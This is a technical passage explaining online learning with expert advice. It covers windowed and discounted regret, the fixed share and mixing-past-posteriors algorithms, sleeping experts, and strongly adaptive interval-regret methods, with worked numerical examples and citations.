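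The second simulation used the counterexample with M equal to a third of the game, or about 333 rounds. The windowed rule ended with a regret of about M/6, which matches the theory. The two full-history methods ended with regret near zero, and periodic restarts and average restart ended well below zero. Because the sequence was designed to defeat the window, the simulation doesn't show how often such data occur in practice.

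### Earlier results in game theory

Game theorists had found a related failure sixteen years earlier. In *Better-reply dynamics with bounded recall*, Zapechelnyuk (2008) studied a player who calculates its regret towards each action over the last m rounds. The player follows a better-reply rule, which means that if some actions have positive regret, it plays only those. Many rules fit this description, and NormalHedge would too if it used regrets from a window, because it gives no weight to an expert with negative regret.

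A simple better-reply rule brings average regret to zero if the player remembers every round, but Zapechelnyuk proved that every better-reply rule can fail if the player recalls only the last m rounds, however large m is. Saran and Serrano (2010), in *Regret Matching with Finite Memory*, describe the example as a game in which the player has two actions, the opponent has three, and the opponent always plays the best reply to the player's average behavior over the last m rounds. For any better-reply rule and any large enough m, there is an opening history after which, from some round on, the player always has at least a fixed positive probability of substantial regret over the last m rounds.

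Schneider and Vodrahalli's counterexample is stronger in one respect, because the adversary fixes the entire sequence in advance, without seeing the learner's choices. It also covers Hedge, which is not a better-reply rule because it always gives every expert some weight. Unlike Zapechelnyuk's result, which is about regret over the window, theirs is about regret over the whole game.

Lehrer and Solan (2003), in *No-Regret with Bounded Computational Capacity*, showed that even a player who remembers only the last k rounds can keep its long-run regret per round below a constant times 1/√k. The player divides the game into blocks of k rounds and forgets everything at the start of each one. It doesn't need a clock, because it marks the start of each block by playing one action about √k times in a row. It inserts a different action wherever such a run would otherwise occur by accident.

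For k = 10,000, the marks and insertions take up at most 202 rounds of each block, or about 2%. This loss is of the same order as the regret, so it doesn't change the rate. The trick works because the player remembers its own actions. In Schneider and Vodrahalli's version of the problem, the player remembers only the experts' gains, so it can't leave such marks. Average restart avoids this problem because it doesn't need them.

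A player can also have a limited number of memory states instead of remembering a limited number of rounds. Lehrer and Solan show in *Approachability with bounded memory* (2009) that a player can eventually achieve the same results under either limit.

Bounded recall can also keep play away from equilibrium when all players learn. In regret matching, a player switches to other actions with probabilities that increase with its regret for not having played them. If all players use this method with unlimited memory, the record of their play approaches the set of correlated equilibria, where no player could gain by replacing one of its actions with another throughout. Saran and Serrano construct a two-player game with only one correlated equilibrium. With any finite memory, players using regret matching in this game can spend almost all their time on a pair of actions that the equilibrium never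 uses.

In other games, a finite memory helps. Saran and Serrano prove that if every position has a series of improving moves leading to a pure Nash equilibrium (one in which nobody randomises), the players reach such an equilibrium and stay there. They cite a similar 2007 result by Marden and colleagues for players who discount old regrets, so windows and discounting lead to the same kind of outcome in many of these games.

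### Other patterns of visible rounds

A sliding window is only one way to limit which rounds a learner can use. Losses may also arrive late or in batches. *Adversarial Online Learning with Temporal Feedback Graphs* (Gatmiry and Schneider, 2024) allows any pattern, as long as the learner knows in advance which rounds it can use at each moment. The pattern can include future rounds. Training a language model to fill in a missing word from the text on both sides is a problem of this kind.

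The counterexample shows that running Hedge on all visible losses, the obvious method in this setting too, can give regret proportional to T whatever the learning rate. Gatmiry and Schneider instead divide the rounds into chains (which they call "orders"), so that each round can use the losses of all earlier rounds in its chain. Hedge works on each chain because the chain is an ordinary problem with a full history.

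If a round belongs to several chains, the learner divides the round's loss among them in fractions that add up to 1, runs Hedge separately on each chain, and averages the resulting shares using the same fractions. For each chain, let S be the sum of the squares of its fractions. The learner's total regret is at most 2√(ln K) times the sum of √S over all chains.

With a full history, there is one chain of T rounds, and the sum is √T. With bounded recall, the learner can use T/M separate blocks of M rounds as chains. Each contributes √M, so the sum is T/√M. This is periodic restarts. The learner can also use every stretch of M consecutive rounds as a chain, giving each chain 1/M of every round it contains. There are then about T chains, each contributing 1/√M, so the sum is again T/√M. This is essentially average restart, so both fixes are instances of the same method.

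The formula also shows how much receiving losses in batches hurts the learner. Suppose a game of 10,000 rounds is split into 100 batches of 100 rounds, and the learner sees each batch's losses only after it ends. A chain can then contain only one round from each batch, so the learner needs 100 chains of 100 rounds. The sum is 100 × 10 = 1000, ten times its value when losses arrive immediately.

Gatmiry and Schneider prove that, with two experts, the method's regret is of the best possible order for bounded recall, batches and delays. But their upper and lower bounds for bounded recall differ by a factor of about 170, so they only loosely constrain the exact regret. It is still an open question whether the method's regret is always within a constant factor of the best possible.

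### When a window is harmless

The counterexamples suggest when a plain window is safe. Each round, A's lead in the window changes by its advantage in the newest round minus its advantage in the round that drops out. So on average, A's lead increases if its advantage is larger now than it was M rounds ago. In rounds 501–600 of the counterexample, A's advantage was the same as 300 rounds earlier, so its lead didn't change.

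If the losses are random and the experts' averages drift slowly in one direction, the lead moves the right way. A window of M rounds then has the same average age of data and the same sensitivity to random noise as a discounted sum whose effective window is (M + 1)/2.

A window of M = 300 rounds matches a discounted sum with an effective window of about 150 rounds. Suppose two experts have random losses of 0 or 1 that average 0.45 and 0.55. With either method, the better expert's lead is on average about 2.5 times its standard deviation, so the worse expert leads less than 1% of the time. If the gap between the averages then starts to shift by 0.001 a round in the worse expert's favor, that expert becomes the better one after 100 rounds. The windowed sum typically takes about 145 more rounds to change leaders, which adds about 10.5 to the learner's total loss. The discounted sum takes about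 114 more rounds, which adds about 6.5. If the shift had begun much earlier, both methods would change leaders about 150 rounds late.

On the first counterexample, these two methods give very different results. The window earns 350, while the matching discounted learner earns about 445.

Sudden changes also do no harm to a windowed learner if they are far enough apart. If A and B take turns gaining and each turn lasts at least 300 rounds, a learner with a 300-round window switches to the right expert 150 rounds into each turn. It therefore collects at least half of all gains, as much as either expert collects over a whole number of cycles. The 200-round turns in the alternation example are too short. A designer who can't rule out changes this close together, but has to delete data after M rounds, can use periodic restarts or average restart, whose guarantees hold for any sequence.

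## How does sharing weight between experts track changes?

After each exponential weights update, fixed share moves a small part of each expert's weight to the others. This keeps every expert's weight large enough to recover quickly. The learner then does almost as well as the best sequence of experts that changes a limited number of times.

### Switching regret

Switching regret is the learner's total loss minus that of the best sequence of experts that changes at most S times. With S = 0, it is ordinary regret. In the earlier example where A and B swap places after round 500, the best sequence with one change loses nothing, so for S = 1 the discounted learner's switching regret is its whole loss of 73.

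In principle, the learner could treat every such sequence as an expert and run exponential weights over all of them. The usual bound would then hold with the number of sequences, N, in place of K. A sequence with S changes has K possible first experts, K − 1 possible new experts at each change, and many possible sets of rounds for the changes. Counting them all gives

ln N ≈ (S + 1) ln K + S ln(T/S) + S.

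For ten experts, 1000 rounds and four changes, N is about 2.7 × 10¹⁵ and ln N is 35.5. The regret bound √(T ln N/2) is then 133. If the changes were known to come every 200 rounds, the learner could restart at each one, and its bound would be 76.

With log loss, no learner can guarantee an extra loss below ln N relative to the best of N sequences of experts. Suppose there are K possible outcomes, and each expert always gives probability 1 to a different one. Each sequence of experts then has zero loss on exactly one sequence of outcomes. The learner's probabilities for these N outcome sequences add up to at most 1, so at least one sequence gets probability 1/N or less, and the learner's loss on that sequence is at least ln N.

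The evidence is weaker for bounded losses. Gokcesu and Kozat (2022), in *Optimal Tracking in Prediction with Expert Advice*, prove a lower bound that contains (S + 1) log K but no ln(T/S) term. In the example, this lower bound is 43, well below 133.

### The fixed share update

Herbster and Warmuth (1998), in *Tracking the Best Expert*, get nearly the same guarantee with only one weight per expert. Their fixed share algorithm has a second parameter, the share γ, and updates the weights in two steps:

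1. The learner makes the usual exponential update and rescales the weights to add up to 1. Call the results vₖ.
2. It sets the new weights to pₖ = (1 − γ)vₖ + γ/K.

With γ = 0, this rule is Hedge. In the original version, each expert shares weight only with the other experts, which is equivalent to using a slightly different γ.

The second step keeps every weight at or above γ/K. If an expert at this floor starts to lose δ less per round than the current leader, it catches up in at most about

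ln(K/γ)/(ηδ)

rounds, however long it did badly before. Making γ a hundred times smaller adds only 4.6/(ηδ) rounds.

In the example with A and B, γ = 0.001 and η = 0.27 are close to the best values for one change in 1000 rounds. With these values, B's weight settles at about 0.002 while A is perfect, slightly above the floor of 0.0005. After the experts swap, B overtakes A in 21 rounds, and the learner's total loss over the 1000 rounds is about 26, compared with about 500 for plain exponential weights.

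Herbster and Warmuth also give a version called variable share, for losses between 0 and 1. Its extra loss depends on the best sequence's total loss rather than on the length of the game. An expert with loss ℓ keeps a fraction (1 − γ)^ℓ of its weight and gives away the rest, so it shares weight only when its loss is above zero.

### Proof of the switching bound

A short proof comes from Cesa-Bianchi, Gaillard and colleagues, in *Mirror Descent Meets Fixed Share (and feels no regret)*, published in 2012. Let h be the learner's loss in a round. By Hoeffding's lemma,

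h − ℓₖ ≤ (1/η)(ln(1/pₖ) − ln(1/vₖ)) + η/8.

Apart from the η/8, the learner can only lose to expert k in a round if ln(1/pₖ) falls. This quantity starts at ln K and never goes below zero. Sharing can raise it again, but only by limited amounts:

- In a round where the comparison sequence stays with the same expert, sharing raises it by at most ln(1/(1 − γ)), because the expert keeps at least a fraction 1 − γ of its weight.
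- When the sequence changes to another expert, that expert's value is at most ln(K/γ), because of the floor.

Adding up the rounds gives

switching regret ≤ (1/η)(ln K + S ln(K/γ) + (T − 1 − S) ln(1/(1 − γ))) + ηT/8.

With γ = S/(T − 1), the large bracket is at most (S + 1) ln K + S ln((T − 1)/S) + S, which is close to the logarithm of the number of sequences. For ten experts, 1000 rounds and four changes, the bound is 137, compared with 133 for exponential weights over all 2.7 × 10¹⁵ sequences.

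For mixable losses, the ηT/8 term disappears. With squared error and η = 2, the bound in this example is 18.8. *Adaptive Bayesian Online Learning via Expert Aggregation* (2026) states the two rates more simply, as order √(TS log(KT)) for bounded losses and S log(KT) for mixable ones.

### Exponential weights over all sequences

Fixed share is exponential weights over sequences of experts, with a suitable choice of starting weights. Abernethy and Saint Croix (2013), in *Fixed Share Forecaster*, show why equal starting weights fail. Among the K^T possible sequences of K experts over T rounds, each expert follows any given sequence of past experts equally often. The learner therefore gives all experts equal weight in every round, regardless of their past losses.

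The starting weights have to favour sequences with few changes. Suppose a random process draws the first expert uniformly, then in each round keeps the same expert with probability 1 − γ and otherwise picks one of the others. A sequence with S changes has probability

(1/K) × (γ/(K − 1))^S × (1 − γ)^(T−1−S).

With two experts, two rounds and γ = 0.1, the sequences AA, AB, BA and BB start with weights 0.45, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.45. Suppose A loses 1 in the first round, B loses 0, and η is set so that a loss of 1 halves a weight. The weights become 0.225, 0.025, 0.05 and 0.45. AA and BA, the two sequences that use A in round two, together have 0.275 of the total weight of 0.75, or about 0.367.

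Fixed share reaches the same number with two weights. After the loss, A has 1/3 and B has 2/3. A keeps 90% of its weight and receives 10% of B's, which gives 0.3 + 0.067 = 0.367. This works because the chance of a change depends only on the current expert, so the learner can merge all sequences currently at the same expert into one weight. With ten experts and 1000 rounds, it stores ten numbers instead of 10¹⁰⁰⁰.

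This process is a hidden Markov model, in which an unobserved state changes at random and each outcome depends on the current state. Here the state is the expert that is generating the data. With log loss and η = 1, an expert's weight is the probability that it is the current state, given all past outcomes. The forward algorithm is the standard way to compute these probabilities, and fixed share is the forward algorithm for this model.

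With a constant γ, changes are 1/γ rounds apart on average. Other models of change lead to other algorithms. *Combining Expert Advice Efficiently* (Koolen and de Rooij, 2008) covers several, including one that directly models the number of rounds between changes. *Expert Hidden Markov Models*, a chapter of Koolen's thesis, expresses most existing methods for tracking the best expert as hidden Markov models and recovers their running times and loss bounds.

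The model can also predict which expert will lead next. In *Policy-Controlled Generalized Share* (2026), a policy uses only past data to choose how to divide the shared weight. If it gives the next leader a fraction q of that weight, the ln K term for the change becomes ln(1/q). With 1000 experts and q = ½, the term falls from 6.9 to 0.7. A bad prediction can raise the term above ln K, because ln(1/q) grows without limit as q approaches zero.

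### Choosing the share

The best γ depends on the number of changes, but the bound is not very sensitive to γ. In the example with four changes in 1000 rounds, a γ ten times too small raises the bound from 137 to 147, if η is adjusted to match. A γ ten times too large raises it to 180, because the learner then shares 4% of the weight between experts every round.

Gokcesu and Kozat also analyse a share of 1/(t + 1) after round t, so γ doesn't have to be chosen. The sum of ln(1/(1 − γ)) over the whole game is then about ln T, and each change adds at most ln(KT). In the example, the bound is about 152. The best η still depends on the number of changes.

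*A Note on Parameter Tuning for On-Line Shifting Algorithms* (Bousquet) tunes γ automatically for log loss. The extra loss is the same as for estimating a coin's bias from its tosses, but memory grows in proportion to KT. *Using and combining predictors that specialize* (Freund, Schapire and colleagues) uses experts that may abstain, called specialists, so a sequence that switches between experts can be represented as a set of specialists that predict in turn. This method is as fast as fixed share, has almost as good a bound, and doesn't require T or S as inputs.

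Another option is to run restarted copies of a learner. *Tracking a Small Set of Experts in Online Convex Optimization* (2026) derives switching bounds from a method that keeps only on the order of log T copies active and does not require the number or times of the changes as input.

### When earlier leaders return

In fixed share, once a former leader's weight has fallen to the minimum, it has no advantage over an expert that has never been good. This is wasteful if the best expert keeps changing among a small group. Yoav Freund asked in 2000 whether a learner could exploit the fact that the best sequence uses only m of the K experts.

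Returning to the same few experts can make ln N much smaller than switching to a new one each time. With 20,000 experts, choosing a new one at each change adds about 9.9 to ln N. If the sequence uses only three experts, choosing those three adds about 28 once, and each later change adds only ln 2, or about 0.7, for the choice between the other two. Freund's direct solution runs fixed share on every possible group and combines the results, but for groups of three out of 20,000 it needs about 4 × 10¹² weights.

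Bousquet and Warmuth (2002), in *Tracking a Small Set of Experts by Mixing Past Posteriors*, change only where the shared weight goes. Instead of dividing it equally, the learner divides it according to the weights that the experts had in the past. In the simplest version, it uses the average of all past weights:

new weights = (1 − γ) × current weights + γ × average past weights.

An expert that held nearly all the weight for a seventh of the game therefore receives about γ/7 per round instead of γ/K.

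A second version gives each past weight vector influence in proportion to 1/age, so recent vectors matter more. Its bound is at most about twice the logarithm of the number of sequences, apart from a small term, because the times of the changes in effect contribute to the bound twice. This version has to store all past weight vectors, while the simple average needs only two numbers per expert. Bousquet and Warmuth reduce the memory by averaging old vectors in blocks whose lengths are powers of two, which leaves at most 21 vectors after 1400 rounds.

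Finding the best sequence of this kind is hard even when all the data is available. Bousquet and Warmuth prove that deciding whether some sequence with S changes among m experts has zero loss is NP-complete, so probably no fast algorithm can do it in general. The learner can still guarantee a loss close to the best sequence's without finding that sequence.

Bousquet and Warmuth could give this update only an approximate Bayesian interpretation. Koolen, Adamskiy and Warmuth later gave an exact one in *Putting Bayes to sleep*, based on specialists that abstain in some rounds.

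### Experiments with returning leaders

Bousquet and Warmuth tested the methods on artificial data with 20,000 experts, squared error and η = 2. Outcomes were coin tosses. The good expert predicted within 0.15 of the outcome, for an average loss of 0.0075 per round. The other experts predicted within 0.5, for an average loss of 0.083.

In the first experiment, the good expert changed every 200 rounds for 1400 rounds, in the order 1, 2, 1, 2, 3, 1, 2. Exponential weights without sharing settled on expert 1 and did well only when that expert was good. Fixed share recovered after every change, with about the same extra loss each time. Mixing past weights lost less than fixed share in the four segments where an earlier leader returned.

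The size of the effect is plausible. The good expert's advantage multiplies its relative weight by about e^0.15 per round. With γ = 0.0043, an expert needs about 100 rounds, half the segment, to catch up from the fixed-share floor, compared with about 49 from γ/7.

The proved bounds do not explain this improvement. For these settings, the bound on extra loss is about 59 for mixing with 1/age and 54 for fixed share. Mixing has the better bound only when returns are frequent and the pool is very large, so the evidence for its advantage in shorter games comes from the simulations.

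Other experiments varied the pattern:

- **Ten leaders, three cycles.** Ten experts took turns of 200 rounds, so each had to wait about 2000 rounds for its next turn. Fixed share did slightly better in the first cycle, when every leader was new. Mixing did clearly better afterwards.
- **A single change.** The two methods performed identically.
- **Long and short turns.** One expert led for 200 rounds at a time and another for 50. Fixed share did worse than exponential weights without sharing, because 50 rounds were too few for the second expert to rise from the floor. With mixing, that expert began each turn from a higher weight than the last, and after five short turns it could take the lead in time.

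Averaging all past weights worked about as well as the 1/age version, despite its weaker bound. Variable share improved both fixed share and mixing. The tests favour these methods in one respect because Bousquet and Warmuth set γ and the other parameters using the true number of changes and group size.

### One analysis for several kinds of regret

Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues' proof covers comparison sequences that spread their weight over several experts, as well as switching sequences, and it allows each round to count by a different amount. The bound then depends on the total weight of the rounds and the sum of all increases in experts' comparison weights from one round to the next.

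A gradual change therefore counts no more than a sudden one. If the comparison moves 1% of the total weight from expert A to expert B in each of 100 rounds, the increases add up to 1, the same as for a single switch.

Discounted regret is another special case. If the comparison stays with one expert and the rounds count more the more recent they are, that expert's weight rises by at most 1 in total. Fixed share tuned for a total weight U then has discounted regret of at most about

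√((U/2)(ln K + ln(eU))).

For ten experts and a discount factor of α = 0.99, U is 100 and the fixed share bound is 19.9, compared with 10.7 for discounted exponential weights. But the fixed share update doesn't use the discount factors, so the same run satisfies the bound for any increasing weights with the same total. Counting only the rounds in one interval gives a bound on interval regret, and Adamskiy (2014) notes in *A Closer Look at Adaptive Regret* that two other approaches to that problem turned out to be fixed share.

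The analysis also covers a variant that projects the weights onto the set where every weight is at least γ/K, instead of mixing in equal weights, and has almost the same guarantee. For returning leaders, the analysis simplifies Bousquet and Warmuth's proofs and slightly improves their bounds.

### Sharing compared with discounting

Discounting shrinks every lead by the same percentage, while sharing limits large leads and barely affects small ones. With two experts and γ = 0.001, one sharing step increases a weight of one in a million to about one in 2000. Discounting by raising the weights to the power 0.99 increases it only to 1.15 in a million. A weight of one third hardly changes under either method.

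| Method | What it keeps of the past | Parameters besides η | Numbers stored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discounting | Every lead, shrinking by a fixed percentage per round | α | K |
| Fixed share | Small leads almost in full, large leads up to a limit | γ | K |
| Mixing average past weights | The same, plus which experts led before | γ | 2K |

Fixed share is therefore better at using one expert's small, lasting advantage. With γ = 0.001 and η = 0.27, if one of ten experts is steadily better by 0.01 per round, it eventually gets 68% of the weight, compared with at most 15% under discounting with α = 0.99.

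Fixed share also has the better guarantee for switching regret. A discounted learner that forgets faster adapts sooner after each change but has more regret in all other rounds. For ten experts, 10,000 rounds and ten changes, the best compromise is a window of 66 rounds, which gives a bound of about 2100, compared with 720 for fixed share. With the number of changes held constant, the discounted learner's bound grows like T^(2/3) and the fixed-share bound grows like √(T ln T).

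Discounting and fixed share can perform about equally well on data without noise. In the example with A and B, a discounted learner with α = 0.9 and η = 0.745 loses about 10 points, and fixed share with the same η and γ = 0.001 loses about 11. Discounting also has the better guarantee when the goal is recent performance, and a designer can set α from the desired effective window without estimating how many changes will occur.

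Fixed share can also be used to choose how much old data to forget. In *Cost-Sensitive Online Window Size Selection for Portfolio Management* (2026), the experts are investment rules with different window lengths, and each expert's loss includes the cost of its trades. The floor on the weights keeps every window length available if market conditions change.

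## Can one algorithm serve every timescale?

A single algorithm can have low regret on every stretch of the game, long or short, which also gives it low discounted regret for every discount factor. It runs about log₂ T copies of an ordinary learner, started at different times. Its regret bound is larger by a factor of order √(log T) than the bound for a learner built for one known timescale.

### A window as a measure

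A window can be part of the learning rule or part of the performance measure. A windowed rule computes its weights from only the last M rounds, and on some data it falls behind the best expert by a fixed amount per round. A windowed measure scores the learner on the last M rounds but lets it use all past data.

Interval regret, one such measure, is the learner's loss on rounds a to b minus the loss of the expert that was best on those rounds. In the earlier example where A and B swap places after round 500, exponential weights have almost no ordinary regret, but their interval regret on rounds 501 to 1000 is about 491.

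In 2007, Hazan and Seshadhri defined adaptive regret as the largest regret on any interval. *Online Learning with Gradient-Variation Interval Regret* (2026) points out that a bound on this quantity doesn't scale with the interval's length. With expert advice, the best possible bound over T rounds is of order √T, which is no use for intervals of 100 rounds in a game of 10,000. In *Strongly Adaptive Online Learning* (2015), Daniely, Gonen and Shalev-Shwartz therefore required regret on every interval of τ rounds to be close to what a learner could guarantee if it played only those rounds. They call an algorithm that achieves this, up to powers of log T, strongly adaptive.

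### Discounted regret as an average over windows

The identity of Yang and colleagues, mentioned earlier, gives the exact weights in this average. If R₁ is the learner's regret against one fixed expert over the last round, R₂ over the last two and so on, then

discounted regret = (1 − α)(R₁ + αR₂ + α²R₃ + …).

To check this, count how much weight each round receives on the right. A round from s rounds ago lies in the windows of length s + 1, s + 2 and so on, but in no shorter one. Its total weight is therefore

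(1 − α)(α^s + α^(s+1) + α^(s+2) + …) = α^s,

which is its weight in discounted regret. For the newest round, s is 0 and the total is 1, so the weights on the windows add up to 1 and the right-hand side is an average. In a game of T rounds no window can be longer than T, so the window that covers the whole game takes all the remaining weight, α^(T−1).

A discount factor covers a broad range of timescales. With α = 0.99, a window of τ rounds has weight 0.01 × 0.99^(τ−1). The mean window length is 100 rounds, which is the effective window, and the median is 69. Windows of ten rounds or fewer have 10% of the weight, those longer than 100 rounds have 37%, and those longer than 300 have 5%.

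The same counting works for any weights that never increase with age. The window of length τ is then weighted by the drop in weight from the τ-th most recent round to the next older one. If the last M rounds count equally and older ones not at all, the only drop comes after M rounds, so the average reduces to the regret over the last M rounds.

### One guarantee for every discount factor

Suppose an algorithm's regret is at most ψ(τ) on every interval of τ rounds. Its discounted regret is then at most the corresponding average of ψ. If ψ is concave, Jensen's inequality limits this average to the value of ψ at the mean length, so

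discounted regret ≤ ψ(1/(1 − α)).

The last step loosens the bound only slightly. If ψ(τ) = c√τ and α = 0.99, the exact average is 8.9c and the simpler bound is 10c.

The algorithm doesn't use α, so the bound holds for all discount factors at once. The argument also assumes nothing about the loss function. But the bound can overstate the discounted regret, because interval regret compares the learner with the best expert on each window separately, while discounted regret compares it with one expert throughout.

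### Does the converse hold?

As the example with A and B showed, low discounted regret for a single α does not imply low regret on every interval. Low discounted regret for every α does not imply it either, if the bound holds only at the end of the game. Suppose A is always right in the first half and always wrong in the second, B is the reverse, and the learner follows B throughout. The learner's regret against either expert is at most zero over every window that ends at the last round, so its final discounted regret is at most zero for every α, but its regret on the first half is T/2.

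If the bounds hold for every α after every round, a converse does hold, with a small loss. The earlier formula for ordinary regret in terms of D_t, the discounted regret after round t, extends to intervals. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Regret via Discounted-to-Dynamic Reduction*, use a version of it for comparators that change over time. For rounds a to b, the formula is

interval regret = D_b + (1 − α)(D_a + … + D_(b−1)) − αD_(a−1).

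The last term causes the difficulty because D_(a−1) can be as low as −n, where n is the effective window, if the learner did much better than the expert before round a. The interval regret can then be higher by almost n. If discounted regret never exceeds c√n, the interval regret over τ rounds is at most about c√n + cτ/√n + n. Setting n near τ^(2/3) makes this bound of order τ^(2/3).

Using several discount factors within one interval improves the regret bound to order √(τ ln τ). The interval's regret can be written as a weighted sum of discounted regrets, each ending at a different round of the interval. The effective window is short for those ending near the start and longer for those ending later, so rounds before the interval get very little weight.

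### Experts that sleep

When B replaces A as the better expert, a copy of the learner that starts in round 501 has no record of A's earlier success to overcome. The times of such changes are unknown in advance, so the learner starts copies at many different times, and a master algorithm treats them as experts. At any moment some copies haven't started and others have finished, so the master must be able to combine experts that are sometimes inactive, or "asleep".

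Freund and colleagues gave a general method in 1997, building on earlier work by Avrim Blum. In each round, the learner predicts with the experts that are awake, using their weights rescaled to add up to 1. It then updates the awake experts' weights in the usual way and rescales them so that their total stays the same. Sleeping experts keep their weights.

Suppose three experts have weights 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the third is asleep. The other two give rain probabilities of 0.8 and 0.4. Under log loss, the learner predicts their weighted average, (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.4)/0.8 = 0.65. If it rains, their weights become 0.615 and 0.185, which still add up to 0.8. The third expert's weight stays at 0.2, as it would have if that expert had been awake and had predicted 0.65, like the learner.

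A sleeping expert is treated as if it copied the learner's prediction, so the usual proof still applies. With log loss, the learner's total loss over the rounds when an expert is awake exceeds that expert's by at most ln(1/w), where w is the expert's starting weight.

For mixable losses, one algorithm comes close to serving every timescale. In each of T rounds, a new version of each of the K experts wakes and stays awake until the end, and all KT versions start with equal weight. For any interval, some version of the interval's best expert wakes exactly at its beginning, so regret on the interval is at most ln(KT)/η. With squared error, ten experts and 1000 rounds, this bound is 4.6. By the averaging identity, discounted regret is then also at most 4.6 for every α, compared with a bound of 1.15 for a learner that knows α in advance. All the awake versions of one expert make the same predictions,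 so they can share a weight and the learner doesn't need 10,000 weights. The resulting algorithm is fixed share with a share of 1/t in round t.

When losses are only assumed to be bounded, the best learning rate depends on the interval's length. The regret bound for an interval of τ rounds becomes ln(KT)/η + ητ/8. With ten experts and 10,000 rounds, the best η for intervals of 100 rounds is 0.96, which limits regret on them to 24. Over the whole game, this rate gives a bound of about 1200, compared with 240 for the best rate. The best rate for the whole game gives a bound of 121 on intervals of 100 rounds, which is useless because regret over 100 rounds can't exceed 100. The master therefore needs copies tuned to different interval lengths.

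### A grid of intervals

A game of 1000 rounds has 500,500 intervals, far too many to run a separate copy of the algorithm on each. Even starting one copy each round and running it until the end would mean 1000 copies by the last round.

Daniely and colleagues use only intervals whose lengths are powers of two. For each length 2^k, the first interval begins in round 2^k and the others follow it end to end. For example, the intervals of length 4 are rounds 4–7, 8–11, 12–15 and so on. Each round t lies in one interval of every length up to t, so ⌊log₂ t⌋ + 1 copies of the algorithm are active in that round, or ten in round 1000.

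These intervals are enough because any other interval splits into a few of them, with lengths that first grow and then shrink. Daniely and colleagues give the example of rounds 1–30, which split into pieces of length 1, 2, 4, 8, 8, 4, 2 and 1. Rounds 501–1000 split into nine pieces, the longest of which is 512–767. Orabona's general bound is that an interval of τ rounds needs fewer than 2(⌊log₂ τ⌋ + 1) pieces.

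If regret on each piece is proportional to the square root of its length, the short pieces add little to the total. For rounds 501–1000, the square roots of the nine pieces' lengths add up to about 50, while √500 is about 22. On any interval, the sum is less than five times the square root of the interval's length.

An algorithm can also start fewer new copies per round. *Adaptive Regret of Convex and Smooth Functions* (2019) starts just one, by keeping only the longest of the intervals that begin in the same round. This works if the copy's regret bound holds in every round while it runs, because that copy can then replace the ones for the shorter intervals.

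### The master's weights

In the algorithm of Daniely and colleagues, a copy with a life of τ rounds has its own learning rate η = 1/√τ, or ½ if that is smaller. The master works as follows:

1. When a copy wakes, its weight is η.
2. In each round, the master picks one of the awake copies at random, in proportion to the weights, and follows it.
3. After the round, it multiplies each awake copy's weight by 1 + ηr, where r is the master's expected loss minus the copy's loss.

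On a copy's interval, the master's regret against the best expert is its regret against the copy plus the copy's regret against the best expert. The copy has low regret because it is an ordinary learner playing a game of τ rounds.

We can bound the first part by dividing each copy's weight by its starting value. The master's expected loss is the weighted average of the copies' losses, so the updates don't change the total of these rescaled weights. The total grows only when a new copy wakes, which adds 1. In the first 1000 rounds 1994 copies wake, so no copy's rescaled weight can exceed 1994. A copy that did much better than the master would need a rescaled weight above that limit, so the master's regret against a copy that is active for 256 rounds is at most 138.

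Since the learning rate 1/√τ does not depend on the number of copies, the master's regret contains a factor of log T. *Improved Strongly Adaptive Online Learning using Coin Betting* (Jun, Orabona and colleagues, 2016) reduces this factor to √(log T) with a master that has no learning rate. For each copy, the master simulates a gambler who starts with one dollar and bets on whether the master's loss will be larger than the copy's. The gambler stakes a fraction of their wealth equal to the master's total regret against the copy so far, divided by the number of rounds in which the copy has been awake, including the current one. The copy's weight is proportional to the stake, or zero if the gambler is betting that the master's loss will be smaller. A copy that keeps beating the master gains weight because the gambler's wealth and the fraction staked both grow.

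### The guarantee and its price

With K experts, this algorithm's regret on every interval of τ rounds is of order

√(τ(ln K + ln T)),

and it takes about log₂ T times as long to run as a single learner. By the averaging identity, its discounted regret is of order √((ln K + ln T)/(1 − α)) for every α. Yang and colleagues made this observation ten years after the algorithm appeared, and it needs no change to the algorithm.

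The bound's constants are large. When the copies run exponential weights and there are ten experts and 10,000 rounds, the proved bound for an interval of length τ at the end of the game is about 77√τ. This is less than τ only when the interval is longer than about 5900 rounds, so the theorem guarantees nothing on shorter intervals.

In simulations of a shorter game, Jun and colleagues ran 1000 experts for 600 rounds, with a different best expert in each third. Averaged over 50 runs, their algorithm caught up after the changes faster than the others tested and had the lowest loss after settling. Fixed share adapted most slowly, even though its parameters used the true number of changes, but its later loss was competitive. Unlike in the theory, each new copy started from the master's current weights instead of equal ones. The copies also ran twice as long as the compact grid requires, which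 worked better than the original grid with about the same amount of computation.

Low interval regret also limits switching regret. A sequence of experts that changes S times divides the game into S + 1 stretches, and adding up their bounds gives a total of order √((S + 1)T ln(KT)). Fixed share has a bound of the same order when it is tuned to S, but this algorithm doesn't need S as an input.

A comparator can also drift gradually instead of switching. Luo and Schapire showed in 2015 that, in prediction with expert advice, optimal interval regret still guarantees near-optimal regret against a drifting comparator. Wang, Zhao and Zhou (2026) prove in *On the Relation Between Interval Regret and Dynamic Regret* that this guarantee does not hold for every set of choices. A learner that picks points in a round ball can have optimal regret on every interval and still have regret of order T^(3/5)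 against a comparator that moves a total distance of 1, even though order √T is possible.

The reason is the curved edge of the ball. A comparator can stay optimal by moving along this edge as the losses change direction, and no fixed point does as well over a long interval. A fixed point does nearly as well over short intervals, but the regret bounds for many short intervals add up to more than the bound for one long interval. Wang and colleagues restore the optimal order by running the interval algorithm on a larger ball with modified losses.

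### Merging learners with different discount factors

Another approach is to run copies of an algorithm with different discount factors and merge them. *Discounted Online Convex Optimization* did this in 2025 for gradient descent. If the discount factor α is known, a step size proportional to √(1 − α) gives discounted regret of order 1/√(1 − α). The copies have effective windows of T, T/2, T/4 and so on, down to a chosen minimum. A game of a million rounds with a minimum window of 1000 uses 11 copies.

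The usual guarantee for Hedge doesn't cover this merger. Hedge compares its experts by one common measure, but each of these copies has low regret under a different discount factor. The 2025 method instead merges the copies one at a time, using a rule from *Prediction strategies without loss* (Kapralov and Panigrahy, 2010).

The rule combines two learners by tracking the second learner's discounted lead over the first and giving the second almost no weight until that lead is large. With an effective window of 10,000 rounds and the rule's other parameter set to one in a million, the second learner has all the weight by the time its lead reaches about 1490 points. Because the rule waits for a large lead, the combination can fall behind the first learner by at most about 0.005 in discounted loss.

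The protection for the first learner holds for the rule's own discount factor and for all longer windows. The method therefore starts with the copy with the longest window and merges in the others from longest to shortest, so that each merger adds a shorter timescale without spoiling the guarantees for the longer ones. The final discounted regret is of order √(ln T/(1 − α)) for every effective window between the minimum and T.

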